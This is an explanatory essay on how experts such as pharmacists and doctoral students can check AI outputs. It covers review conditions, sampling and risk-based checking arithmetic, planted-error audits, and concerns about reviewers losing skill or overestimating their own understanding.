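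Research funders also have to protect their reviewers' time. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas. It also limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, after noticing that some were submitting unusually large numbers. The limit is probably easier to enforce, because counting applications is easier than proving that AI developed an idea.

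### What a reviewer needs

For review to work as oversight, the reviewer needs evidence she can check the output against, the skill to interpret it, enough time, and the authority to refuse. Someone also has to measure how many errors she catches, because her approval alone doesn't show whether her review is effective.

The table applies these conditions to two invented cases. In one, an AI recommends changes to the prescriptions of patients leaving hospital, and a pharmacist checks the recommendations. In the other, an AI extracts results from published trials, and a doctoral student checks them before his group combines them in a review article.

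| Condition | Pharmacist | Doctoral student |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Has the patient's record, but it may omit a herbal remedy | Has the full papers, but not those the AI failed to find |
| Skill | Knows the common drugs well, and rare transplant drugs less well | Knows the biology, but may confuse a standard error with a standard deviation |
| Time | Patients are waiting to go home | Can return to a paper tomorrow, until the deadline |
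| Authority | Can hold a prescription, but needs a doctor to change it | Can correct the table, but his supervisor decides whether to delay the article |
| Measurement | The hospital hears about some errors when patients return | Usually nobody rechecks the table |

The student's position seems better except in the last two rows. He may find that a quarter of the extracted numbers need correcting and still have no power to postpone the article. Training may also be a problem. In *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Issues in Science and Technology), Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work, but only 27% believed they had adequate training in them.

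Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to override the system, but pressure from colleagues can discourage her from doing so. For example, a ward manager may complain to a pharmacist who holds up 20 discharges in a day. A hospital can check for this by comparing how often she refuses the AI's recommendations on busy and quiet days. If she refuses half as often when the wards are full, and the AI is just as accurate on those days, the reason is probably pressure from colleagues or lack of time.

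To measure how many errors she catches, the hospital can mix recommendations for fictitious patients into her queue, some with planted errors. If she corrects 30 of 40 planted errors, her detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. This may overstate her usual detection rate, because errors that people invent can be easier to spot than an AI's own, and because she may check more carefully if she suspects a test. A second pharmacist should therefore recheck a random sample of the real recommendations she accepted. The student's group could likewise recheck 50 randomly chosen numbers from his table, which might take an afternoon.

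### Two hundred outputs a day

If the AI produces 200 prescription recommendations a day and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes almost 17 hours, slightly more than two pharmacists could do in eight-hour shifts without a break. If the hospital can spare one pharmacist for four hours, she can spend 72 seconds on each recommendation, or check 48 properly and leave the rest.

Suppose also that the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, or ten errors a day, and that a pharmacist who spends five minutes on each recommendation she reviews corrects 60% of the wrong ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume she never changes a correct recommendation to a wrong one. For risk-based review, assume that the 48 recommendations with the highest risk scores contain seven of the ten errors.

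| Method | Recommendations checked | Pharmacist hours | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 200 | 16.7 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Random sample | 48 | 4 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Chosen by risk | 48 | 4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

Even in a full review, the pharmacist misses errors they can't recognise, and probably misses more in the 15th hour than in the first. Hospitals that can't pay for full review may still call it that while giving the pharmacist less time. The pharmacist would then still sign every recommendation, but with only 72 seconds for each, the detection rate would probably fall below 60%.

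Random sampling protects few patients directly, since about three-quarters of the errors never reach the pharmacist. Its purpose is to estimate the AI's error rate. In 20 working days she would check 960 recommendations and correct about 29 errors. That is 3% of the sample, and dividing by her detection rate of 60% gives the true figure of 5%. A hospital that had never measured her detection rate would believe that the AI was wrong only 3% of the time. Sampling is also poor at finding rare errors. If one recommendation in 1,000 contains a lethal dose, a month's sample has a 38% chance of including none of them.

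Choosing cases by risk does best for the patients here, but only because the risk scores are good. The scores might depend on the patient's age, the danger of the drug and the AI's confidence. They will miss an error in a case that looks routine, such as a normal dose of a common painkiller for a patient whose kidney disease nobody recorded. If the hospital checks only high-risk cases, it will never learn how many errors the others contain.

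Mixing high-risk and random checks reduces the number of corrections only slightly. If the pharmacist checks 38 high-risk recommendations and ten random ones from the rest, she corrects about 3.5 errors a day instead of 4.2, but the hospital gets a sample of 200 supposedly safe recommendations a month. If a software update introduces a new kind of error among the supposedly safe recommendations, the sample gives the hospital some chance of noticing.

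### Reviewing the method instead of every answer

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, published in November, Sanchez and Yu (2026) address the shortage of expert time by proposing five tiers for grading the methods that produce explanations. The tiers cover whether the system is accurate and the explanations faithful and relevant, whether experts can review them properly, whether they stay stable and clear to different readers, whether they work on new kinds of data, and whether they lead to predictions that later tests confirm. A high grade could help a hospital or laboratory decide which explanations deserve an expert's attention, though it wouldn't verify any single answer.

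The second tier deals with expert time. Sanchez and Yu recommend presenting explanations in forms experts already use, and starting with borderline cases and high-risk groups. They also suggest grouping cases that follow the same logic. If 80 of the pharmacist's 200 recommendations lower a dose because of poor kidney function, she could check that rule once and then look for patients it doesn't fit. This would save hours, but only if the explanations are faithful. Grouping cases under "poor kidney function" doesn't help if the model was responding to age instead.

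They also call for blinded review with *negative controls*, examples that should fail. A study of an inherited heart disease used both. A method called iterative random forest searched more than a billion candidates for genes and pairs of genes that might contribute to the disease. Heart biologists then reviewed the top-ranked candidates mixed with middle-ranked and random ones, without knowing which were which. If they had also found ways to justify the random candidates, their approval of the top-ranked ones would have meant little. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five suggestions tested.

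Yu helped to develop this method, so Sanchez and Yu's high marks for it are not an independent assessment. But they rate it only "partial" on the second tier, because very large sets of candidates are still too much for biologists to review. The other three methods they grade also get "partial" there. Sanchez and Yu suggest that specialised AI systems could do some of the auditing once people have tested them for safety. This would save time but give experts another system to check.

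### Do reviewers keep their skills?

People who check AI output all day do less of the work that taught them how to check it. The most direct evidence of harm comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Four centres had introduced an AI that points out *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

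A fall of six percentage points within a few months is worrying, but the doctors may not have lost skill. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived and 1,382 in the three months after, so the doctors may have been rushed. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before it arrived. Since such tools usually raise detection, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

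People who are still learning may have more to lose from using AI. In a 2026 randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who let it write the code, but they weren't assigned to use it that way and may already have been keener to learn. The supervised medical students in the survey by Ong, Sui and colleagues may also have learned from AI, though the only evidence is their own ratings.

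Customer support provides somewhat better evidence that people learn from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied agents who worked with an AI that suggested replies. When the AI went offline, agents who had used it still handled problems faster than they had before it arrived, which suggests they had learned from it. Support agents see many good replies to similar questions and soon find out whether a reply worked, whereas a pharmacist who approves a correct dose usually hears nothing more about it.

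Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Few scientists today could calculate a logarithm by hand, and science hasn't suffered. Scientists don't have to check their calculators, though, while the pharmacist in the prescription example is there to catch the AI's mistakes. If the AI makes ten errors a day and she catches 60%, four remain. If a better AI makes five errors and she catches only 40%, three remain, so patients are safer although she has become worse at her job. But if a faulty update brings back the ten errors, she will now miss six.

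Hospitals can preserve some of this practice, for example by having the pharmacist write her own recommendation for five patients a day before seeing the AI's. At five minutes each, this would take 25 minutes a day, and the hospital could also use the results to check whether her unaided accuracy is falling. No long-term study has established how many cases are enough to maintain the skill.

### Producing more and understanding less

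Scientists can also misjudge how much they understand. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett made this argument in *Nature* in 2024 and explained it in an interview with Scientific American, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*. They worry that AI will lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, and that this could happen even if the technical problems, such as hallucinations, disappear.

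They describe three illusions. In the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people mistake knowledge they can access for their own, as when someone with a search engine feels well informed. In the *illusion of exploratory breadth*, scientists assume that the questions AI can answer are the only ones worth asking. In the *illusion of objectivity*, they assume that an AI has no point of view or represents all of them, although it reflects the people who built it and the data they used.

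The illusion of explanatory depth matters most for expert review, because a researcher who overestimates her understanding will also overestimate her ability to check an AI's explanation. The illusions of exploratory breadth and objectivity affect which errors anyone could find. Messeri and Crockett compare science that relies on a few AI systems to a farm with one crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. If 40 laboratories use the same model to choose their statistical methods, their results may agree because they all repeat the model's mistake.

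Scientists can work well without understanding every tool they use. Most biologists who use an electron microscope couldn't build one, but somebody understands how it works. With an AI's prediction, there may be nobody who can explain why it came out as it did.

A second reply is that training can teach scientists to doubt. Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, who were not responding to Messeri and Crockett, describe how structural biologists learn to assume that every protein structure is wrong in some way and adjust their conclusions. This is a good habit, but those biologists know where structures tend to be wrong. Aiken and colleagues add that the limitations of many AI systems aren't always apparent.

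AI might also broaden research, as AutoDiscovery did when it drew attention to lobular breast cancer. Across science as a whole, though, the evidence so far suggests that research using AI is narrower. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published more and got more citations, but that research using AI covered a nearly 5% smaller range of topics. AI may have caused this, or scientists may have used it mainly in fields that already had plenty of data. Crockett proposes that funders support varied research and, if necessary, reserve money for work that AI can't do.

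A research group can test for the illusion of explanatory depth with less effort. In older psychology experiments, people gave lower ratings to their understanding of everyday objects, such as zips and locks, after trying to explain how the objects worked. Before the group submits a paper, a supervisor could ask a student to explain an AI-assisted analysis at a whiteboard, without the AI. If the student can't explain why the analysis left out 11 patients, the supervisor has found something to check, even if every number in the table matches its source.
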